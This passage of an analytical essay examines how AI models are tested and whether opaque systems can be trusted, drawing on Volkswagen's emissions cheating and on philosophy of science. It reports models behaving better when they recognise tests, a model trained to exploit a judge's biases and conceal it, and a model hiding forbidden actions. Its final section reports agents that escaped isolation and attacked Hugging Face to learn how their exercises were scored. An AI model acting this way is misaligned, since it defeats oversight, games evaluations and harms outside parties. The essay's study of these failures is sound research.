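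Strictly speaking, testers should restart their count of failure-free running time after every change, including a repair. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by it. In their figures for a military-style command and control system, whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The developers had found the common faults early and were left with the rare ones. In some large programs, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testing would hardly ever reveal such a fault, but with 5,000 copies in use, somebody would encounter it about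 once a year.

An AI system can change even when its model's weights stay the same. If a company connects a tested chatbot to a user's email, the chatbot can send messages that it could only draft during the tests.

### Cars that recognised a test

For many years, American regulators measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, where a driver ran the car on rollers, following a standard pattern of speeds. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the work and published the results in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

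Regulators asked Volkswagen to explain, and the company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled the cars for a software update, but Californian regulators tested them again and found little improvement. In September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve its next models, Volkswagen admitted that its engine software detected official tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

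More laboratory tests would not have exposed this. With each passed test, the rule of three would have given a lower ceiling on the share of Volkswagens that broke the limit, but that ceiling would have been wrong every time because the cars ran differently during tests.

Researchers later found the cheat in the code itself. In 2017 Moritz Contag and his colleagues described a program that searched about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible cheating device in more than 400 of them, covering eight years of production. They could state exactly which conditions the software checked. They also found a different device in a Fiat Chrysler car.

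The engineers who caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests did so by measuring exhaust, although the case is often used to show that regulators must look inside a machine. They succeeded because they tested the cars in conditions the software treated as ordinary driving. Reading the code then established why the cars behaved differently and which other cars did the same, which would have taken years to find out by driving.

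Volkswagen's engineers put the defeat device in the engine software on purpose, as instructions that another engineer could read. A language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and researchers can't yet search its weights for that behavior the way Contag searched the engine software.

### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. This is not sinister in itself, because models have learned from text that includes a great deal about AI tests, and many test scenarios are rather obviously artificial, such as one where a company secret is left in an email for the model to find. It becomes a problem if the model behaves better because it has noticed the test.

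In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In their tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But models also became more likely to write in their chains of thought that they were probably being tested. In one experimental training run, the rate of such statements rose from 2% to 20.6%.

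The models acted covertly less often when the researchers altered their chains of thought to make them more aware of being tested, and more often when the changes made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test. The measure of test awareness could also be too low, since it misses any model that recognises a test without writing that down.

Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month. In about 13% of conversations with an automated tester, the model voiced suspicions that it was being tested. In early 2026 Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no flagrant misbehaviour. But according to Anthropic's system card (the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks), the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without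 many more experiments. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment.

Throwing out the conversations in which the model noticed the test would probably remove a disproportionate share of the scenarios in which people most want to know what a model would do. Those scenarios are dramatic and unlikely, such as a chance to escape from a company's control, and models probably notice tests most often in scenarios like that. If models noticed tests at random, throwing out 20% of a million trials would matter little, because the rule of three works almost as well with 800,000.

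Watching a model in actual use is the equivalent of driving the car on a real road. Companies can do this, though it takes away some of their users' privacy. The great advantage is that there is no test for the model to recognise, but any failure found this way has already happened to somebody. Tests of agents can also do real damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### What looking inside has added

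Anthropic tested how much inside evidence helps in March 2025, using a deliberately flawed model. Some of its researchers had trained the model to get high scores from an automated judge by exploiting the judge's known biases, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave the model to four teams of other researchers, who knew that something was wrong with it but not what. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the problem. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, did not find it.

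This is good evidence that outsiders with more access find more, but weaker evidence that interpretability helps. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the model's internals, and the data contained documents about the quirks. They also knew there was a flaw to look for, whereas someone checking an ordinary model doesn't know whether it has one.

Anthropic has since used internals to check its real products. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers found patterns of activation that seemed to represent the idea that a situation was fake, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. The model misbehaved somewhat more often, though it still compared well with earlier models. This is like testing the Volkswagen in a laboratory after disabling the software that detects laboratory tests. However, the method depends on the researchers having identified the right patterns, and suppressing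 activations can change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

Nanda (2025) noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering, or pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction, had worked better here than more complex techniques. He used this result to explain why his team was giving up on reverse-engineering whole models and turning to work whose usefulness it could check on current ones.

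Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports that in rare cases early versions of the model did something forbidden and then tried to hide it. Researchers found that internal features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. This supported the view that the model hadn't simply made a mistake, which would have been hard to establish from its behaviour alone. But the researchers already knew which episodes to examine.

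### Whether internals can reveal deception

Amodei hopes that interpretability will eventually work like a brain scan, revealing a tendency to lie that a model hides in conversation. Nanda (2025), writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that people should not count on this. He predicts that current research will not produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, whether from inside or outside. He wants interpretability to be one of several defences, and expects it to make them more reliable, but not reliable enough.

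He also thought that people were holding the two kinds of evidence to different standards. They rightly observe that a clever model could fool a behavioural test, and then conclude that researchers must look inside, without asking whether a model could fool that method too. This criticism is fair, because researchers who look inside a model for signs of deception and find none face the same difficulty as testers who find no failures. In one way their difficulty is worse, since testers can at least calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, while nobody knows how to calculate how likely a tool is to miss a kind of deception that nobody has yet identified.

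Knowledge of a model's internals can still be useful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect one thing, such as a request about weapons. It doesn't explain how the model works, but it takes little enough computation to run on every conversation, and researchers can measure how often it is right on examples where they know the answer. Nanda also lists other safeguards in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, including training a model to be more forthcoming and setting traps that might tempt it to reveal what it intends.

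A commenter under Nanda's post preferred to read a model's chain of thought where possible, and doubted that evidence from the model's internals could convince other people that it was deceptive. Volkswagen's experience suggests that being able to convince others matters. The company argued with regulators for more than a year about exhaust measurements, and would surely have argued longer about a pattern in a few thousand numbers that only specialists could interpret.

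The protection from combining imperfect safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses one dangerous case in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous case in 1,000 will get past all three. If they all miss the same cases, one in ten will still get through, as it would with a single safeguard.

Aircraft engineers once hoped to get round the testing problem by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. Butler and Finelli calculated that if three versions each failed on one input in a million, independently of one another, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested that independence in an experiment published in 1986. They ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a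 million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are harder to handle than others, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones.

Safeguards for AI could easily fail together. If a model behaves honestly because it recognises a test, the testers will see good behaviour, its chain of thought may contain nothing suspicious, and a probe for deception will correctly find none. The probe is more likely to add information in real use, when there is no test to recognise and the model may behave differently.

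## When ignorance of a technology is a reason for worry

A company may test a model as well as it can, still be unable to say how the model works, and have to decide whether to release it. The argument for alarm is that people should be concerned because the possible harm is large and testing can't rule it out. But "concerned" could mean several things, and these premises support some of them much better than others.

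### Three conclusions

Someone who hears that nobody fully understands AI might conclude that it is dangerous, or only that nobody has shown it to be safe, or that somebody should find out more before people rely on it. People can easily switch between these conclusions without noticing.

The fact that nobody fully understands AI doesn't show that it is dangerous. Philosophers call this an argument from ignorance, because it treats a gap in people's knowledge as a fact about the thing they don't know. In 1900 nobody knew how aspirin worked, but it was fairly safe. It is just as bad to infer that something is safe because there is no evidence of harm. When Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, it had no evidence that the drug harmed a fetus, but nobody had looked properly.

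Ignorance can still be weak evidence of a problem. A manuscript that no editor has read probably contains more typos than an edited one, and a reader can infer this without finding any. Similarly, it is reasonable to expect more hidden faults in a model than in a program whose parts engineers have checked. But this inference depends on knowing how unchecked work usually turns out, and it does not show whether the faults matter.

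The conclusion that nobody has shown AI to be safe is more modest, since it is only about the evidence. What people should do about it depends on who has the burden of proof. Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. A furniture company can usually sell a new chair without anyone's approval, because a bad chair is unlikely to do much harm before people stop buying it.

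A person can accept the practical conclusion that somebody should find out more while thinking that the technology is probably safe, just as a house buyer may pay for a survey even though she expects the house to be sound. Amodei's proposals for more research and more disclosure fit this conclusion best.

The fourth premise, that the possible harm is large, is more useful if it rests on things people know about AI. If "possible" means only that nobody can rule the harm out, the premise is true of almost anything people don't understand, and it adds nothing to the first premise. A man with a sealed box can't rule out that it contains a bomb, but he has little reason to worry unless he knows something else, such as that the box is ticking. People know that some AI agents can break into computers, because agents have done it, but they don't know when an agent will do it again. Together, these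 two facts make the worry reasonable.

### Trusting what nobody can follow

Philosophers were discussing a similar problem before large language models existed, because scientists were relying on computer simulations that nobody could follow step by step. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result, and essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all this. Most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because they run through so many steps so quickly that no person or group could reproduce or understand them. Humphreys thought this was new in science. Philosophers had always studied knowledge as something people have, and computers were starting to "push humans away from the centre".

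Opacity comes in degrees, but the word "opaque" doesn't distinguish them. By this definition, a process is opaque to someone who knows 99% of what matters about it as well as to someone who knows nothing. Opacity can also end. Humphreys thought it would disappear from some simulations if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations.

Language models are harder to understand than the simulations he had in mind. A climate scientist can't follow every step of a simulation, but unlike the developer of a language model, she knows what the steps are for.

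If opaque results were untrustworthy, scientists would have to throw out a great many of them. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argued that they don't have to. They borrowed a theory from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup is more likely to be good than if a bad machine had made today's cup by luck. The person drinking the coffee doesn't need to know how the machine works. Durán and Formanek said that scientists may likewise believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though they can't check each step.

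They then had to explain how anyone can tell that a simulation is reliable without following it, and they listed four ways:

- Scientists can verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate the results against measurements.
- They can see whether very different models agree, as one team did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
- They can look at how well the method has worked before.
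- They can rely on expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek considered weak evidence on its own because an expert's opinions may be idiosyncratic.

Goldman required a process to be reliable, but he didn't require people to know that it is. Durán and Formanek also wanted scientists to have reasons for trusting their checks. For instance, a simulation that uses random numbers depends on the program that generates them, so somebody should check that the numbers are random. This leads to a chain of checks on checks. Hardwig had said that a chain of trust between people must end with somebody who has the evidence, but Durán and Formanek admitted that they couldn't say where their chain of checks ends.

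Their argument, like London's defence of accurate but unexplained medicine, refutes the idea that people should never trust what they can't follow. It doesn't show that any particular AI model deserves trust, and three of their four methods work less well for language models than for simulations. Engineers can't verify that a model solves the right equations, because nobody has equations for being a good assistant. Models from different companies may agree because they learned the same mistakes from much the same text. And no model has a long record.

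Durán and Formanek called a process reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. That standard is good enough for making espresso, but not for a program that picks out murder suspects from photographs, if its rare mistakes send innocent people to prison.

Astronomers offer an example of how to use an opaque method carefully. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes, produced the first image of a black hole's shadow in 2019 from observations made in 2017. Its data are so sparse that many different images would fit them, and the analysis is slow. Machine learning could speed it up. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that astronomers may trust such a method without understanding its inner workings, but only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. They were more worried about some of the conventional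 simulations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Those simulations are also opaque, and astronomers might use them to train the new methods.

Few users of AI could meet this condition, although it sounds permissive. A company that gives an agent a week's work to save money won't usually pay somebody to repeat it by another method.

### Opaque models and the world outside

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, thinks people blame opacity for a problem that comes from a lack of evidence. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, she argues that scientists can learn about the world from a model they don't understand, provided they have good evidence connecting the model to what they are studying. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

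She begins with a model that anyone can understand. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were the same kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. This showed that mild preferences could segregate a town, but not that they had segregated any actual town. Although the model was completely transparent, people couldn't use it to explain why their own cities were segregated without evidence of why people really move house.

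Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer in photographs, and doctors can learn from it because they already know a good deal about how a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records. It is harder to learn from because it seems to rely partly on which tests doctors ordered, and ordering a test doesn't cause disease. The third guesses from photographs on dating websites whether people are gay. Its makers thought it supported a theory that hormones before birth affect sexual orientation, but its accuracy alone can't show what causes sexual orientation. Since scientists can learn more from some of these networks than from others, Sullivan concludes that opacity isn't the main obstacle to learning from them.

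Other philosophers have objected that scientists gain only a weak kind of understanding if they don't know what a network has picked up on. A more basic difficulty for anyone worried about safety is that Sullivan was writing about what a network can teach people about cancer or segregation. She accepts that opacity can prevent them from understanding the network itself, and people who worry about what an AI agent will do want to understand the agent.

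Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, later gives an example closer to the question of safety. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a simpler model that people could read, trained on the same data, had learned that patients with asthma were at very low risk. This was true because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. Sending them home because of the prediction would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same thing, so they did not put it into use.

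The case partly supports Sullivan. The network's predictions about patients in hospital were accurate, and testing it on more records of the same kind would only have confirmed them. The weakness was in inferring that patients who would survive in hospital would also be safe at home. But the researchers noticed this problem by reading the rules inside a model, so the case also supports people who want to look inside models. A doctor might have spotted it by asking what usually happens to patients with asthma, although apparently nobody had thought to ask.

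Sullivan concludes that opacity matters more when mistakes do serious harm, because people then need stronger evidence before they rely on a model. In a further article, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan says that a greater risk from error calls for more transparency as well as more checking of the model against the world.

### Having to give reasons

Vincent Müller gives a different reason for caring about opacity, which is that people have to justify their actions to one another. A woman refused a credit card wants to know whether the bank had a good reason, and a full account of the computer's arithmetic wouldn't satisfy her.

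Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow if the bank could find out why its system refused her but won't say, as with the secret formula behind Eric Loomis's risk score. It is standard if the bank's own experts don't know either, which is close to collective ignorance. It is deep if experts couldn't remove it whatever they did.

Müller's example of deep opacity is about data. A hospital that publishes anonymous records can't promise that nobody will ever identify the patients, because it can't know what other data or cleverer methods people will have in ten years. This doesn't show that researchers will never understand neural networks, but a company that releases an AI agent has one similar problem, because it can't test how the agent will behave with tools and websites that don't exist yet.

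Müller also says that he can't be responsible for what he cannot know. That standard would be rather lenient for companies, because a company can recognize its own ignorance and decide to wait. Müller's own example from criminal law suggests a stricter view. The runner Oscar Pistorius shot his girlfriend through a closed bathroom door and said he believed a burglar was behind it. He still received a sentence for murder, on the grounds that he had meant to kill whoever was there.

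Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich, asks when people should accept what an AI system tells them. Some philosophers think that if an authority is more reliable than you are, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two will only make you less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks this goes too far. He would have people defer to a system of proven reliability by default, but hold back in four situations:

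- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- An equally reliable authority disagrees with it.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably didn't take into account.

Lange says it is reasonable to distrust a system that hasn't proved reliable, and that people who do so are not just afraid of new technology. He thinks few current systems meet his standard, although some narrow ones for reading medical images come close.

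This is the second of the three conclusions, and Lange doesn't claim more than that. Distrusting a system means withholding belief from it, which is different from believing that it will do harm. His account is also about advice. A doctor who distrusts a diagnosis can ignore it, but a company can't protect itself from somebody else's AI agent by not believing it.

### What finding out is worth

None of these philosophers says how much evidence is enough. A small calculation helps to show what the answer depends on.

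Suppose that each use of a machine brings a benefit of 10, in any units, and each failure does 5,000 units of harm. The machine is equally likely to be a safe one that never fails or a faulty one that fails once in every 100 uses, and nobody can tell which it is.

Using a safe machine is worth 10. Using a faulty one also brings the benefit of 10, but it costs 50 on average (a hundredth of 5,000), so it is worth −40. Somebody who uses the machine without knowing which it is can therefore expect:

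½ × 10 + ½ × (−40) = −15

Leaving the machine alone is worth 0, so that is the better choice. If its owner could first find out whether it is safe, he would use a safe machine and gain 10, or leave a faulty one alone and lose nothing. He would gain 5 on average, so he should be willing to pay up to 5 to find out.

Now suppose that a failure costs only 500. A faulty machine's failures then cost 5 on average, so using it is still worth 5. Using the machine without knowing whether it is faulty is worth 7.5. The owner would use it whether it was safe or faulty, so finding out couldn't change his decision and is worth nothing to him.

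| Cost of a failure | Using it blind | Best choice without finding out | Finding out first | Most that finding out is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −15 | Leave it alone | 5 | 5 |
| 500 | 7.5 | Use it | 7.5 | 0 |

The owner is equally ignorant in both cases, but his ignorance matters only in the first. Even there, he doesn't have to believe the machine is dangerous. He would be right to leave it alone although it would work 199 times out of 200 on average.

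People who disagree about the odds may still agree that it is worth finding out. Suppose an optimist thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the machine is faulty. If a failure costs 5,000, using the machine without checking is worth 5 to her, so she would go ahead where the first owner would refuse. But finding out first would be worth 9 to her, an improvement of 4, so she would pay almost the same amount as the first owner to learn more about the machine.

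An owner can test a machine for faults without looking inside it. If the tests are harmless and resemble real use, 138 in a row without a failure would bring the chance that the first owner's machine is faulty below one in five, and he would then do better to use it. Checking for rarer failures would take far more tests, as it does with cars and aircraft.

The example also assumes that the owner pays for the machine's failures himself. Suppose that a failure costs 5,000 but 4,500 of that falls on other people. The owner loses only 500, so he will use the machine either way and won't pay anything to find out whether it is faulty. For everyone combined, using it without knowing is still worth −15, and finding out would be worth 20 if it stopped him from using a faulty machine. His neighbours therefore have good reason to worry about his ignorance, even though it is no problem for him.

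Nobody knows the right numbers to put into the calculation, so we can't use it to work out how risky AI is. But it shows that not understanding a technology isn't enough to settle whether to use it, and it suggests which other facts to ask about.

### Five conditions

Ignorance of how a technology works is more worrying when everyone shares it, because then people have no expert to ask about a new situation or a fault.

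The outside evidence also needs to cover how people intend to use the technology. The network that recognises skin cancer had learned mainly from pictures of white skin and was unreliable on other skin. Its good results were real, but they gave patients with dark skin no reason to rely on it.

The size of the possible harm matters, as the calculation shows, and so does how far the harm can spread. People can tolerate learning from mistakes if each one does little harm and that harm doesn't spread.

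A system that acts on its own leaves less time to correct a mistake. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a program that wrongly identifies an unarmed person as a threat. If the program only alerts a guard, he can see on the video that the person is unarmed. If it controls an autonomous weapon that is out of radio range, nobody can stop it. Wood and Rebera add that having a human in charge isn't always much protection, because people may trust the machine too readily, and nobody is quick enough to step in when computers trade shares at high speed.

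Finally, it matters whether those who vouch for a technology must explain themselves when something goes wrong, and lose something if they were careless.

The table applies these conditions to four cases.

| Condition | Car | Aspirin | Chatbot that corrects spelling | AI agent with network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain how it works | No, specialists can | No, though nobody could until 1971 | Yes | Yes |
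| Outside evidence doesn't cover the intended use | No, for ordinary driving | No, for ordinary doses in adults | No, correct spellings are easy to check | Often, because people give it new tasks |
| Harm could be large or hard to contain | It can kill, but a crash stays in one place | It can kill, but mostly affects the person who takes it | No | Yes, it can reach people who never used it |
| It acts on its own | No, if somebody is driving | No | No, the user can reject a correction | Yes |
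| Those who vouch for it aren't answerable | Mostly answerable, through regulators and courts | Mostly answerable, through regulators and courts | Partly, but little depends on it | Partly, and a great deal depends on it |

The last two columns could describe the same model with the same weights. Engineers would understand it equally badly in both cases, yet it would be reasonable to worry about the agent but not about the spelling. So collective ignorance isn't enough by itself to justify alarm. It becomes a problem when combined with the other conditions, and a company can change several of those without learning anything about the model's internals, for example by taking away its network access or requiring a person to approve its actions.

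Some of the other entries depend on details. Aspirin met the second condition for decades when parents gave it to children with flu, although nobody realised it. A self-driving car meets the fourth. A technology such as dynamite can also be very dangerous without meeting the first condition, but then the reason for worry is something people already know about it.

### An agent with network access

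The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began after OpenAI gave a large number of AI agents hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises.

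All five conditions apply to this case to some degree. Nobody could have predicted the attack from the agents' weights. Whatever tests OpenAI ran beforehand did not prepare it for hundreds of agents working together, and the isolation meant to contain any harm failed. The agents acted for days without anyone approving each step, and they attacked a company that had not agreed to take part in the exercises.

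The incident supports the fourth premise better than any argument about future systems, because it shows that agents can harm outsiders in ways their makers didn't intend. It doesn't show that every agent is likely to cause such harm, or that the harm would be catastrophic. These agents were working on hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible, and most agents do more ordinary work.

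OpenAI did answer for the incident to some extent by letting two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days, and by giving them more than a thousand full records of what the agents had done and written. But they were there by invitation, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR said the report disclosed any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admitted it had been aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, which a drug inspector shouldn't have to consider. METR said this had affected some of its decisions about drafting and editing, but it stood by its findings.

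The investigators described what the agents did and the reasons the agents wrote down, but this doesn't explain why training produced agents that would behave this way. METR has since called for independent investigations of such causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.
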